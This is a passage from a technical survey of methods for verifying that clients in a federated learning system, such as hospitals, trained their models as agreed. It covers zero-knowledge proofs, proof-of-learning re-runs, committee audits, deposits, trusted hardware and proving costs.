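The slope of this loss is 2(2*w* − 3) + *w* = 5*w* − 6, which is zero at the best weight, 1.2. If the clinic stops training at 1.21, the slope there is 0.05.

A verifier can limit how far away the best weight could be without knowing that weight. The penalty makes the slope rise by 1 for every unit of *w*, and the squared error can only add to this because it is convex. Since the slope is 0 at the best weight, a slope of 0.05 means that the best weight is at most 0.05 away. The true distance is 0.01 because the squared error adds another 4 to the rise, but the verifier cannot rely on this without seeing the data.

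With many parameters, the gradient takes the place of the slope. If the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ and $w^*$ is the best model, then

$$\lVert w - w^*\rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert}{\lambda}$$

The client proves that the right side is below an agreed value $\varepsilon$ for its committed data. This requires computing the gradient over the whole data set only once, however many steps training took. ZKBoost similarly checks finished trees instead of repeating their construction.

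A small distance also limits differences in predictions. For logistic regression, the predicted probability differs from the best model's by at most $\varepsilon/4$ times the length of the patient's record as a vector. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the vector has length 1, the difference is at most a quarter of a percentage point.

Rounding could make the gradient look smaller than it is, so the proof represents each number by an interval that is certain to contain the true value. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and uses the upper end of the final interval. Rounding can then only make the proved distance too large, typically by about 0.001 in the experiments.

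Tan and colleagues tested the method on five data sets with logistic regression and support vector machines, another simple kind of classifier. For proof systems that work with single bits, the computation that had to be proved was up to 246 times smaller than when proving all the training steps. For systems that work with additions and multiplications in a field, it was up to 5 times smaller.

### Choosing the seed to bias the model

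The best model does not depend on the order of the records or any other random choice, so a client gains little by trying different seeds. Tan and colleagues measured how much it could gain under an ordinary proof of training. They trained a reference model and 1,000 others with different seeds, then compared their predictions, counting a prediction as confident if its probability was below 45% or above 55%. By choosing among the seeds, a dishonest trainer could push up to 13.4% of the confident predictions towards the opposite class and still give a valid proof for whichever model it chose. Models close to the optimum kept nearly all of the best model's confident predictions.

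A joint seed also prevents this attack, but the client and verifier must set it up before training. Tan and colleagues consider that impractical when many verifiers want to check the same model, since the trainer cannot repeat its training for each of them. This is less of a problem in a federation because all its members can agree on one source of randomness per round.

### Fitting the method to a federation

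In federated averaging, clients are supposed to take a limited number of training steps from the shared model and send back the result, not find the best model for their own data. If every client trained to its own optimum, the starting point would not matter, and the second round would give the same result as the first.

A federation could solve this by penalising distance from the shared model instead of large weights. The best local model would then change from round to round, and the same inequality would hold for any convex loss. PoCoFL's personalisation policy nearly does this already, since it requires the gradient of a loss with such a penalty to be small.

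Most neural networks do not have a convex loss, although Tan and colleagues list several types that researchers have rewritten as convex problems. Hospitals could also train only a logistic regression on top of a pretrained network, as in Confidential-DPproof. Differential privacy is harder to combine with this method because the added noise moves the model away from the optimum. A proof that the model is close to the optimum cannot show that the client added the right noise, and an honest client that added a lot of noise might fail the test.

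### Whether these are proofs of training

Fu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues all describe their methods as proofs of training. None of these methods meets the definition by Garg and colleagues, under which the data and random choices determine a single correct model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof concerns the model's loss on the auditor's texts, not how the model came about.

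There is a good case for using the term more broadly. A hospital that receives a shared model usually cares what its partners' data contributed and has little interest in the order of the batches. The experiment with seeds shows that a model can be biased even when every training step has been proved. A federation could also specify the result, such as "train until the model is within 0.01 of the optimum on the registered data". The proof by Tan and colleagues would then cover everything the client had agreed to do, except any rules on privacy or the choice of data.

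This argument does not extend to tests of accuracy or loss on someone else's examples. Those proofs don't involve the training data, so a client could pass with a model it had downloaded or copied from a partner. "Proof of performance" would be a more accurate name for them. Suppose the university hospital suspects the county hospital of free-riding. A good test score would show only that the county hospital had submitted a useful model, while a proof of closeness to the optimum would also tie the model to that hospital's registered records.

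## Proof-of-learning, spot checks and trusted hardware

The most direct way to check whether the county hospital trained as agreed is to repeat part of its training and compare the results. Repeating a step takes about as much computation as the original, which is far less than producing a zero-knowledge proof of it. But whoever repeats the training needs the hospital's records, so the federation has to protect them in some other way. It can split them among several computers, none of which can read them alone, or rely on processors that sign a statement about the code they ran.

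### Logging the training and re-running parts of it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check the work of contractors paid to train one. In their scheme, the trainer keeps a log of:

- the model's weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints
- which records went into each batch
- a hash of the records in each batch
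- settings such as the optimizer and the learning rate

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. The verifier checks it in four steps:

1. It examines the starting weights. If the trainer claims a random start, a statistical test shows whether the weights fit the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
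2. For each pass over the data, it measures the distance between consecutive checkpoints and picks out the few largest changes.
3. It loads the checkpoint before each of these changes, re-runs the logged steps on the logged records, and measures how far its own weights are from the next checkpoint.
4. It accepts the log if every such distance is within a tolerance δ.

Honest training mostly makes small changes, so Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest ones, where they expected a forger's errors to be easiest to spot.

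Clinic B's log would contain the weights (1, 0), (1.2, 0.2) and (1.92, 0.44). The first step is about 0.28 long and the second about 0.76, so a verifier with time for only one check would re-run the second. It would start from (1.2, 0.2), train on the patient with 3 earlier admissions and a 5-day stay, and expect to get (1.92, 0.44).

The tolerance is necessary because floating-point results vary slightly from run to run. These differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same batches. The two final models were 0.955 times as far apart as two models trained independently from different starting points. When they re-ran only a single step, the ratio was about 0.001. Forcing the software to use repeatable operations reduced the full-run ratio from 0.955 to 0.569,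 but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

The verifier therefore has to re-run short stretches of training and set the tolerance above the hardware noise but well below the distance between unrelated models. One checkpoint per pass over the data was enough in these experiments, and many trainers already save checkpoints that often.

Later work showed that a cheater can forge an acceptable log with less work than training takes. Jia and colleagues had analysed several kinds of forgery, but had not proved that every log within the tolerance takes at least as much work to produce as real training. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites research that ties such a proof to hard open problems in learning theory.

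### Exact rounding and honest incentives

One response is to make the re-run match exactly, so that the verifier needs no tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does this by having the trainer calculate with more digits than it needs and round the intermediate results, which removes most differences between machines. A few remain, because one machine may get 0.1234999 and another 0.1235001, which round to 0.123 and 0.124 at three decimals. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. "Optimistic" means that everyone accepts the result unless an auditor challenges it.

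Zhao and colleagues instead try to make cheating unprofitable. They want useful model training to replace the wasteful puzzles that secure some blockchains, so their trainers work for a reward. The protocol sets the random seeds, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen stages of the training. It still allows small differences in the results because machines round differently. A trainer that skips more stages saves more computation but is more likely to lose its reward. The verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of passes over the data, or not at all if the trainer puts down a deposit about as large as the reward.

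The design also has to give verifiers a reason to check. If almost nobody cheats, a verifier can save effort by approving everything without looking, so Zhao and colleagues add a protocol that makes checking worthwhile even when cheating is rare. Their guarantee applies to trainers who cheat to save computation, but someone who wants to damage the model might accept the financial loss.

### Why a federation cannot simply re-run the training

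All of these schemes require the verifier to see the training data at some point. The trainer can publish only hashes at first, but it must hand over the records for any step that the verifier decides to re-run. If the training makes *E* passes of *S* steps each, and the verifier re-runs *Q* stretches of *k* steps per pass, Jia and colleagues calculate that it can expect to see this share of the records:

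$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

A verifier that re-runs one 12-step stretch of each 390-step pass sees about 3% of the records after one pass and 99.8% after 200. If the county hospital made one pass per round, its partners would see nearly all its patients' records within 200 rounds. The verifier also needs the hospital's local weights before and after each stretch, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide.

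### Re-running the training on split data

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, give the re-run to a committee that never sees the data. The committee uses secure multiparty computation, in which several computers calculate together on random shares of the inputs. In the basic version of OPFL, each client takes one training step per round and submits the gradient:

1. Before training starts, each client locks up a deposit and commits to its batches with a Merkle root.
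2. In each round, the client computes its gradient on a GPU as usual and publishes a commitment to it.
3. The client sends shares of the gradient to the committee, which checks jointly that they match the commitment.
4. A random draw then decides which clients to audit.
5. An audited client also sends shares of its batch. The committee checks that the batch belongs to the registered data, re-runs the training step on the shares and compares the two gradients.
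6. The committee reveals only whether each client passed. It forwards the shares of accepted gradients for aggregation, and a client that failed loses its deposit.

The draw has to come after the commitments, or a client could train honestly only when it expected an audit. The committee forwards the same shares it checked, so a client cannot have one gradient approved and submit another. If a client took several local steps per round, it would have to commit to the weights after each step.

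The committee's arithmetic differs from a GPU's, so even an honest gradient will not match exactly. Su and colleagues measure the usual differences in advance by running the same honest steps both ways. For each step, they take the differences across all gradient entries and record the largest, along with the 2nd, 5th, 10th and further percentiles up to the 98th. The limit for each of these measures is its highest value across the steps, multiplied by a safety factor of 3 to 6. The committee applies the limits to both absolute and relative differences.

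Suppose half the entries differ by less than 0.0001 in these trial runs and none by more than 0.001. With a safety factor of 3, the limits are 0.0003 for the median and 0.003 for the largest difference. A client that shifts every entry by 0.002 stays below the limit for the largest difference but exceeds the limit for the median.

### How well the limits worked

Su and colleagues tested OPFL on LeNet and on two language models, BERT-Base with 110 million parameters and a Qwen3 model with 600 million. They trained LeNet in full and used LoRA on the last two layers of the language models. When the limits were set from 100 trial steps, the committee's check accepted every honest gradient, including those from other data sets, longer texts and a different GPU. With only 20 trial steps, it rejected 32% of BERT's honest gradients on longer texts.

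The check also caught every attack tested. Some simulated clients reused old gradients, reversed or enlarged them, or trained with false labels in place of the committed ones. Others knew the limits and searched for a gradient change that would pass the check and cause the updated model to make a wrong prediction. By contrast, up to 90.5% of attacks designed to get past a plain limit on the gradient's length succeeded on LeNet.

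These results apply only to updates that the committee audits, because the researchers assumed that every attacked step would be audited. Each of the more sophisticated attacks also had only one step in which to succeed. A client that stayed within the limits but pushed the gradient in the same direction every round might achieve more.

The limits are also empirical. Nobody has proved that honest gradients always stay within them or that harmful ones always exceed them, so OPFL only partly closes the gap in proof-of-learning. Like a zero-knowledge proof of training, it does not detect poisoned data.

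Privacy depends on a majority of the committee being honest. Su and colleagues assume this, and their implementation has three members who all follow the protocol. If the three hospitals formed the committee, two could collude against the third, and the protocol would no longer guarantee that the third hospital's records stayed hidden. With a zero-knowledge proof, a hospital does not need this trust in its partners because it never sends out its records, even as shares.

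### Where the 625-fold speed-up comes from

Su and colleagues estimated the cost of checking five clients that train a LeNet with 61,700 parameters for 1,000 rounds, using one example per step. The faster version of ZKSL, a recent system based on zero-knowledge proofs, would take 12,190 seconds. OPFL would take 19.5 seconds if it audited 1% of the steps, making it about 625 times faster.

Most of the difference, a factor of almost 100, comes from re-running only one step in 100. Re-running every step would take the committee 1,920 seconds, about a sixth of ZKSL's time. A federation could also sample zero-knowledge proofs, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for frontier AI training. At one percent of ZKSL's time, this would take about two minutes, and the records would stay with the clients.

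The comparison is also rough, because Su and colleagues extrapolated ZKSL's times from its original publication, which used different hardware, and left out the time for communication and commitments. That time could be substantial, since the committee has to check every gradient against its commitment even when it does not audit the client.

### What a 1% check can deter

If the committee audits each update with probability *p*, a client that cheats in *n* rounds escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, the committee has a 1% chance of catching a client that cheats in one round and about a 63% chance of catching one that cheats in 100 rounds, since 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.63.

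A large enough deposit can make cheating unprofitable despite these odds. Suppose a client gains *G* from an undetected cheat, and loses its deposit *D* and gains nothing if the committee catches it. Cheating then loses money on average if

$$pD > (1-p)\,G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D > \frac{1-p}{p}\,G$$

At 1%, the deposit must exceed 99 times the gain from one cheat. If the county hospital saves €20 of computing by skipping a round, it must deposit more than €1,980.

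The table combines this arithmetic with the times that Su and colleagues estimate for OPFL. It assumes that an audit detects every cheat.

| Share of updates audited | Time for 1,000 rounds | Chance of catching one cheat | Chance of catching a client that cheats 100 times | Smallest deposit, as a multiple of the gain from one cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.5 s | 1% | 63% | 99 |
| 5% | 96 s | 5% | 99.4% | 19 |
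| 10% | 192 s | 10% | Over 99.99% | 9 |

The same deposit deters repeated cheating if the federation expels a client the first time it fails an audit. At a 1% audit rate, a client that cheats in every round cheats undetected for an average of 99 rounds before its first audit, so its average total gain is still smaller than the deposit.

Su and colleagues set a higher deposit. For a client that skips 100 of 1,000 rounds, it is 1.76 times the total saving, or 176 times the saving per round. They assume the client keeps all its savings even if the committee catches it, allow for a 1% chance that an honest client loses its deposit by mistake, and add a 10% margin.

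Deposits work best against free-riders, whose gain is roughly the cost of the computing they avoid. Poisoning is harder to deter because the attacker may value the result far more. Lycklama and colleagues found that a single update can be enough to plant a backdoor. With 1% sampling and no other defence, that update would have a 99% chance of getting through, so only a deposit of more than €99 million would deter an attacker who valued the backdoor at €1 million. A federation that fears sabotage therefore has to check every update, at least for its size.

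### Processors that sign for the code they run

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed to stop other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing what is inside. In a procedure called remote attestation, the hardware hashes the code loaded there and signs the hash together with a fresh number from the verifier, which prevents replay. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. Training can run in ordinary floating point at close to normal speed because nobody has to turn it into equations.

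*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system for small devices with Arm's TrustZone that runs a recorder, rather than the training itself, in the protected area. The recorder logs the order of the training program's operations and how the program uses the data, weights, gradients and settings. At the end of the round, the device signs this log together with the update and the server's fresh number. The server rejects the update if, for instance, the program jumped to a different optimizer or something other than the optimizer changed the weights.

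On Raspberry Pi computers, recording made training 9% to 20% slower and used less than 1% more memory. The server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to check a log. In simulations with 100 clients, Sentinel blocked every attempt to plant a backdoor by redirecting the program or replacing its update.

Sentinel is designed for devices hacked by an outsider. It relies on the privileged software that controls the device's memory, and a hospital that administers its own computers could tamper with that software. The server can also read each update, so a federation would need to adapt the design before using it with secure aggregation.

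### Retraining inside the server's processor

The protected hardware can also be on the server, so clients don't need any. Rizzini and colleagues describe a system by Li and colleagues in which the server retrains a random sample of a client's epochs and compares the result with the client's update. An Intel SGX enclave, another kind of protected area, handles the non-linear operations, and an ordinary GPU does the matrix products. Checking takes about 21 seconds for VGG19, a large image network. Li and colleagues report that this is more than 13 times faster than earlier systems that retrain samples in protected hardware.

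Using an enclave on the server's machine solves the problem of who may re-run the training, but the client has to send its records there over an encrypted channel. A flaw in the enclave could then expose patient data to the server's operator, which many hospitals joined a federation to avoid. The sampling arithmetic above also applies, so the server is likely to miss a client that rarely cheats.

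### Signed records of every step

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected memory, for example by observing how a program uses the processor's shared components. If a client extracts the key to an attested connection, it can send any update and still appear to be running the agreed code. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes protected areas that contain no secrets, called exclaves. An exclave prevents outside software from changing the computation but does not hide it. On a hospital's own machine, the computation does not need to be hidden, because the records belong to the hospital. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor.

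ExclaveFL, which earlier versions of the paper called VerifiableFL, splits each round into tasks such as local training, adding privacy noise, and aggregation. For every task, the hardware signs a record with hashes of the inputs, the code and the outputs. An auditor then joins the records wherever the output of one task matches the input of another:

- If someone changed an update on its way to the server, its hash no longer matches and the link is missing.
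- If a hospital skipped the privacy noise, its training output leads directly to the aggregation.
- If a hospital swapped its data between rounds, the Merkle root in its training records changes.

The auditor needs only hashes, so the data remain private. However, the audit detects violations only after the fact.

Guo and colleagues measured a training slowdown of less than 12%. Ten rounds of training GPT-2 with four clients, each with an Nvidia H100 processor, took 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721. By comparison, VeriLoRA's zero-knowledge proofs slowed the training of a larger language model by a factor of about 140, even without the commitments. Guo and colleagues also checked the simulated records of 100 clients over 1,000 rounds, which took 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage. A program that removed abusive text from each client's data before training took another 257 seconds. The auditor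 can use the program's signed record to confirm that the client trained on the cleaned version.

True exclaves do not exist yet because they need changes to AMD's proprietary firmware. Guo and colleagues tested a substitute that runs on existing AMD processors. It keeps the signing key in software on the main processor, where an attacker has a better chance of extracting it.

| Design | Where the protected hardware is | Reported cost | Main weakness |
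|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Client | 9–20% longer training | Relies on privileged software on the client's device |
| Retraining in an enclave | Server | 21 s to check VGG19 | Client's records go to the server's machine |
| ExclaveFL | Clients and server | Less than 12% lower training speed | Full version needs new firmware |

### Trusting the manufacturer

All three designs require the federation to trust a chip manufacturer to build the hardware correctly and keep its keys safe, and they assume that nobody attacks the chip physically. Guo and colleagues rule out attackers extracting keys from the security processor because this takes a lot of money and expertise, and Zhang and colleagues leave physical attacks to further research. The assumption is harder to accept in a federation than in a data centre, because the suspected cheat owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed. A hospital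 could rent its processors from a cloud company, as Guo and colleagues did for their tests, but it would then have to store patient records in the cloud, and its partners would have to trust the cloud company.

The signature also identifies only the program that ran. As Rizzini and colleagues point out, someone with the right expertise still has to read the code and confirm that it implements the agreed training. The equations behind a zero-knowledge proof need the same check. Later audits are harder with trusted hardware, because checking a signature depends on certificates and services that the manufacturer runs and changes over time. An auditor may no longer be able to check the signature ten years later, whereas checking a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof requires only the proof, the verification key and the round's public values, all of which the hospitals can store themselves.

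## What proving costs a whole federation

Generating a new proof for every client in every round takes a lot of computation, which a federation can estimate before it builds anything. A hospital needs very little storage to keep a proof for years.

### Estimating the cost in advance

The estimate needs five numbers:

- *K*, the number of clients in a round
- *s*, the number of local steps each client takes
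- *p*, the time to prove one step
- *v*, the time to check one client's proof
- *b*, the size of that proof

If a client trains for *s* steps and each step takes time *p* to prove, the client needs *s* × *p* for proving. When each of *K* clients sends one proof, the server receives *K* × *b* of proofs and takes *K* × *v* to check them, where *b* is the size of one proof and *v* is the time to check it. If clients send a separate proof for every step, both server figures are multiplied by *s*. The federation can measure *p*, *v* and *b* by proving a few steps of the real training specification on the kind of machine its clients own.

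The server cannot finish a round until the slowest client's proof arrives. If client *k* trains for a time $t_k$ and then proves its $s_k$ steps at $p_k$ each, the round lasts about

$$\max_k\,(t_k + s_k\,p_k) + Kv$$

One client with a machine half as fast as the others' roughly doubles the length of the round for everyone, as does one with twice as many steps to prove. If the specification requires one pass over the data, a hospital with 40,000 records has four times as many steps as one with 10,000, and the small hospital has to wait for the large one. A fixed number of steps per round avoids this, but the large hospital then uses only part of its records in each round.

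A client with too little memory cannot make the proof at all, unless it can split the computation into smaller pieces. Some systems also need a one-off setup. Rizzini and colleagues list setup at 785 seconds and each client's proof at 82 seconds for VerifBFL, which proves the accuracy of a small digit classifier.

### Why the cost grows with epochs, data and model size

The work in a training step on *B* records with a model of *N* parameters is roughly proportional to *B* × *N*, because every record passes through every layer. Going through *D* records *E* times takes *E* × *D* / *B* steps, so the total work is roughly proportional to *E* × *D* × *N*, regardless of batch size. The county hospital's 10,000 records make 157 batches of 64 or 79 batches of 128, but each larger batch takes about twice as long to prove. Larger batches save only the work done once per step, such as Kaizen's check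 of the previous proof.

Ordinary training grows in the same way, so the ratio of proving time to training time stays fairly constant as the data set grows. The problem is that this ratio is large. Rizzini and colleagues estimate that proving one training step takes about 100 times as much work as proving one run of a finished model. The backward pass explains only part of this, since it adds about two matrix products per layer to the one in the forward pass. Much of the rest probably comes from processing many records in each batch and from linking each step to the next.

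Tan and colleagues avoid the factor *E* by proving only that the model is close to the optimum.

### Fifty steps with a ten-million-parameter network

Suppose 100 clients train VGG-11, the image network that *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* used to test Kaizen, and each takes 50 local steps per round. At the preprint's figures of 22 minutes per step, 103 milliseconds per check and 1.36 MB per proof:

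- each client proves for 50 × 22 minutes, or about 18 hours
- the server checks all the proofs in 100 × 0.103 seconds, or about 10 seconds
- the server receives 100 × 1.36 MB, or 136 MB of proofs

The server's share of the overhead is negligible. At 4 bytes per parameter, the updates total 4 GB, and the proofs add about 3% to that traffic.

The clients' share is much harder to accept. Kaizen's batches contain 16 images, so those 18 hours cover only 800 images. One pass over a hospital's 10,000 images would take 625 steps and nine and a half days of proving per round. Even at 50 steps per round, 100 rounds would take 76 days, and the clients together would use about 183,000 machine-hours, or 21 years on one machine.

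### Two cheaper federations

Bontekoe and colleagues take roughly 150 seconds to prove one round of training for LeNet, a much smaller network, and the proof is 70 kB. If 100 clients each take that long and work in parallel, proving adds a little over four hours across 100 rounds, and the server receives 7 MB of proofs per round.

The logistic regression by Garg and colleagues falls between the two. Its two measured proving phases took about 4,200 times as long as ordinary floating-point training and about 370 times as long as training in the proof's own finite field. A hospital deciding whether to adopt proofs needs the larger ratio, because it would otherwise train in floating point. The smaller ratio excludes the slowdown from switching to field arithmetic. Both ratios leave out the offline phase, which Garg and colleagues did not time.

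If a hospital can reuse the data checks while its registered records stay the same, it spends 3,690 seconds on them once and 518 seconds on the online phase in each round, or about 15 hours over 100 rounds. The server then has more work per round than each hospital. Each online proof is 196 MB and takes 24 seconds to check, so 100 clients send almost 20 GB per round, and one machine needs 40 minutes to check their proofs.

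| 100 clients training | Proving per client and round | Proofs received per round | Proving over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 50 steps (Kaizen) | 18 hours | 136 MB | 76 days |
| LeNet (Falafel) | 150 seconds | 7 MB | 4 hours |
| Logistic regression (Garg and colleagues) | 9 minutes, after 1 hour once | 20 GB | 15 hours |

The three cases involve different models, amounts of data and machines, so the table compares budgets rather than methods.

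### Which federations can afford proofs now

A group of hospitals or banks can already prove that they trained a small neural network or a logistic regression as specified, even if the regression runs on top of a pretrained network. In the examples above, each client needs less than a day in total to prove 100 rounds of either. Proving the training of a network with ten million parameters is practical if clients take few steps per round or can use a graphics processor.

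Proving that a client fine-tuned a large language model correctly is feasible for a small number of texts. VeriLoRA takes 249 seconds to prove one step on one text with a 13-billion-parameter model, so 10,000 texts take about 690 hours on one GPU. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use in their estimates, this costs about $1,400, or about $4,500 if the client has to repeat the commitments at every step. A hospital could pay that and spread the steps over many GPUs. But the server has to check every step separately, at 3.7 seconds each. On a single machine, this takes about 10 hours for one client and about 43 days for 100 clients. A federation of this size would need recursion or many machines to check the proofs.

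ACORN proves only that an update is within limits. Rizzini and colleagues list its proving times on a laptop processor as 3.9 seconds for a small digit classifier, 76 seconds for ResNet-20, a small image network, and 226 seconds for a text model. A phone charging overnight could produce some of these proofs, but a full proof of training would take far longer. The server's work scales well, since checking 500 ResNet-20 updates takes about two and a half minutes.

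### Ways to cut the cost

The fastest reported provers run on graphics processors (GPUs). Sun and colleagues need less than a second per step for ten million parameters, so 50 steps would take under a minute instead of 18 hours. Part of that difference comes from the simpler network and the absence of recursion. Rizzini and colleagues say that one of the main reasons proving remains slow is that few recursion methods run well on GPUs. Until that changes, a federation often has to choose between fast proving and one short proof per client.

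Training only LoRA adapter weights reduces the client's upload, its commitment to the update and the work of secure aggregation in proportion to the number of trained weights, about 256-fold for the matrix in the earlier example. Proving time falls less, because most of it still goes into the passes through the frozen model.

Reducing local training from 50 steps per round to 10 cuts the VGG-11 client's proving time from 18 hours per round to less than 4. But federated averaging uses many local steps to reduce the number of rounds. If the federation then needs 500 rounds instead of 100, each client still proves 5,000 steps, and the federation needs 400 extra rounds of communication. The change saves total proving time only if the number of rounds grows less than fivefold.

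Clients can keep training while they prove earlier rounds. They no longer wait for proofs, but the amount of proving work stays the same, and a backlog builds up if proofs take longer than rounds. With a new round every hour and 18.3 hours of proving per round, a client needs 19 machines to keep up. These machines can work on different rounds at the same time because each round starts from a shared model that the client already knows, so the proof for round 8 does not depend on the proof for round 7. The federation also has to decide what to do when an update turns out to be invalid after other clients have trained on models that include it.

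**Sampling.** A client can commit to its weights after every step and prove only the steps that the server then picks at random. If the server picks 5 of 50, the client does at most a tenth of the proving. How well this works depends on the cheat:

- A free-rider that skipped all 50 steps is certain to fail, because every step the server could pick is false.
- A client that skipped half the steps escapes with a probability of about 2.5%.
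- A client that trained honestly for 49 steps and inserted a poisoned change in the other escapes with a probability of 90%.

Sampling within a round therefore defends well against free-riding but poorly against sabotage. Proving that each step stays within a size limit would reduce the damage one unchecked step can do, but it would require an extra proof.

A client could combine some of these savings by training adapters on a GPU and proving a tenth of the steps in the background. But the proofs would cover only those sampled steps, so joining them recursively would not give the federation Kaizen's guarantee for the whole run.

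### Paying someone else to make the proof

A hospital without suitable hardware could have a cloud company generate the proof. A dishonest company could not forge a proof of a false statement, because soundness applies to any prover. But the company needs the witness to generate the proof, and the witness includes the patient records and local weights that the proof is meant to hide.

Rizzini and colleagues mention related research on collaborative SNARKs, in which several provers each hold a random share of the witness and produce the proof together. The earlier example split the number 8 into shares of 5, 12 and 91 on the hundred-hour clock. To multiply the hidden 8 by a public 3, each prover triples its own share, which gives 15, 36 and 73. These add up to 124, or 24 on the clock. The provers can also add hidden numbers without communicating, but to multiply two hidden numbers they must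 exchange messages, which takes time and bandwidth. The records stay hidden unless enough provers collude, so a hospital would want to hire companies that have no reason to do so.

A protected processor in the cloud could also keep the witness hidden from the company. A hospital that trusts such a processor could skip the proof and let the processor sign for the training directly. But with a proof, someone who breaks into the processor may leak the records but cannot use the processor's signing key to pass off false training.

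Outsourcing may also relieve the client less than it seems to. In *When FL Clients Cannot Train*, Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026) examined 29 systems in which a helper, such as a gateway working for a sensor, does some or all of a client's training. They point out that the device still has to protect its data, communicate with the helper and track the state of training. In their experiments on Raspberry Pi computers, labels that never left the device could still be inferred from the gradients exchanged during training. They also showed that an authenticated message does not establish that the helper did the prescribed work. A proof would solve this last problem but not the others. A client whose proof is made from shares also has to upload its data and weights once for every prover, and possibly the intermediate values of training too.

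### Half a million times, or 2 to 10%

Estimates for very large models seem to differ enormously. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described the computing overhead of SNARKs as enormous, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote their estimate as about 500,000 times the cost of training. Their own proposal, published in June 2026, puts the overhead at 2 to 10% for a model like Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million. It concerns one developer and an auditor rather than a federation, and works as follows:

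1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the specification, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, its processors hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. Monitoring devices hash the traffic between machines, as independent evidence of what the machines computed.
3. The auditor picks a step, and some of the values in it, after the hashes are fixed.
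4. The developer repeats that part of the training and proves that the chosen values are correct and match the hashes.

The proofs cover the floating-point operations that the GPUs actually performed, at about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. They check only a sample, because proving a whole run this way would take far too much computation. Checking 4,605 entries of each large matrix product leaves about a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of missing an error in 1% of the entries.

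The earlier 500,000-fold estimate compares the work of proving a computation with the work of doing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues present their 2 to 10% overhead as about five orders of magnitude lower, but it covers only the extra work the developer does during training to make later proofs possible. Most of this overhead comes from forcing the GPUs to give exactly the same result every time, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% on texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% on texts of 8,192. Hashing adds an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%.

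The proofs are a separate item, and they are cheap because there are few of them. For a run of 100,000 steps, the budget covers 10,000 proofs of single operations and ten of whole steps, which together cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. Proving one whole step takes about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs about $14,000, even with sampled entries. At that price, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as training the model. Without sampling, the same GPUs would need roughly 170 years to prove a single step.

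The spot checks also support a weaker conclusion. If a cheat changes only one in every 10,000 entries, a sample of 4,605 has about a 63% chance of missing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for errors below 1% is not a theorem, and they rely on the hashes and network records to catch what the sample misses.

The proposal is also a design with 13 open problems, not a working system. The number of constraints per operation and the speed of the prover are assumptions. Nobody has proved the backward pass in native floating point for a language model with even a million parameters. Kaizen's larger network used fixed-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle to the floating-point proof would force them to rethink the protocol. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts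 models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The monitoring devices cannot detect traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

A federation could borrow parts of this design. A hospital that trains on one machine has no network traffic to record, but the proof can refer instead to the commitment to the update it submits. The hospital could train on a GPU in ordinary floating point, hash the intermediate values and prove a few entries on request. For a small model, this might take far less computation than a full proof, though it would have the same weakness against small changes.

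### What is in use

The systems for proving a client's training are research prototypes. Rizzini and colleagues call for a shared benchmark, partly to find out whether phones could prove the claims that need more computation or only organisations could. A shared benchmark would also improve the estimates above, because published measurements use different machines and often omit setup or checking time.

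Commercial work on proofs for machine learning has focused on running finished models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes DeepProve, an open-source system that can prove the output of a language model, but calls such industry systems "early-stage infrastructure" rather than a replacement for ordinary model serving. Some services also check proofs for others, such as zkVerify from Horizen Labs, which employs two of the researchers behind the survey by Rizzini and colleagues.

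Working federations rely on protections other than zero-knowledge proofs. Some of the industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer secure aggregation or encrypted computation, and Google's keyboard system uses protected processors on the server side. Signed hardware records are probably the form of evidence of local training that is closest to practical use. Guo and colleagues built their prototype on NVFlare, Nvidia's federated learning toolkit, so an organisation that already uses NVFlare would not have to start from scratch.

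## What an accepted proof does not show

Even if every proof in every round passes, the three hospitals' shared model can still be harmful. The statement they proved may leave out something important, such as whether the records are genuine. It may also be false, if a mistake in the proof system let someone prove it anyway. An auditor should look for these failures separately, because better rules can fix an incomplete statement, but only a repair to the cryptography can fix a faulty proof.

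### Harmful data and poor specifications

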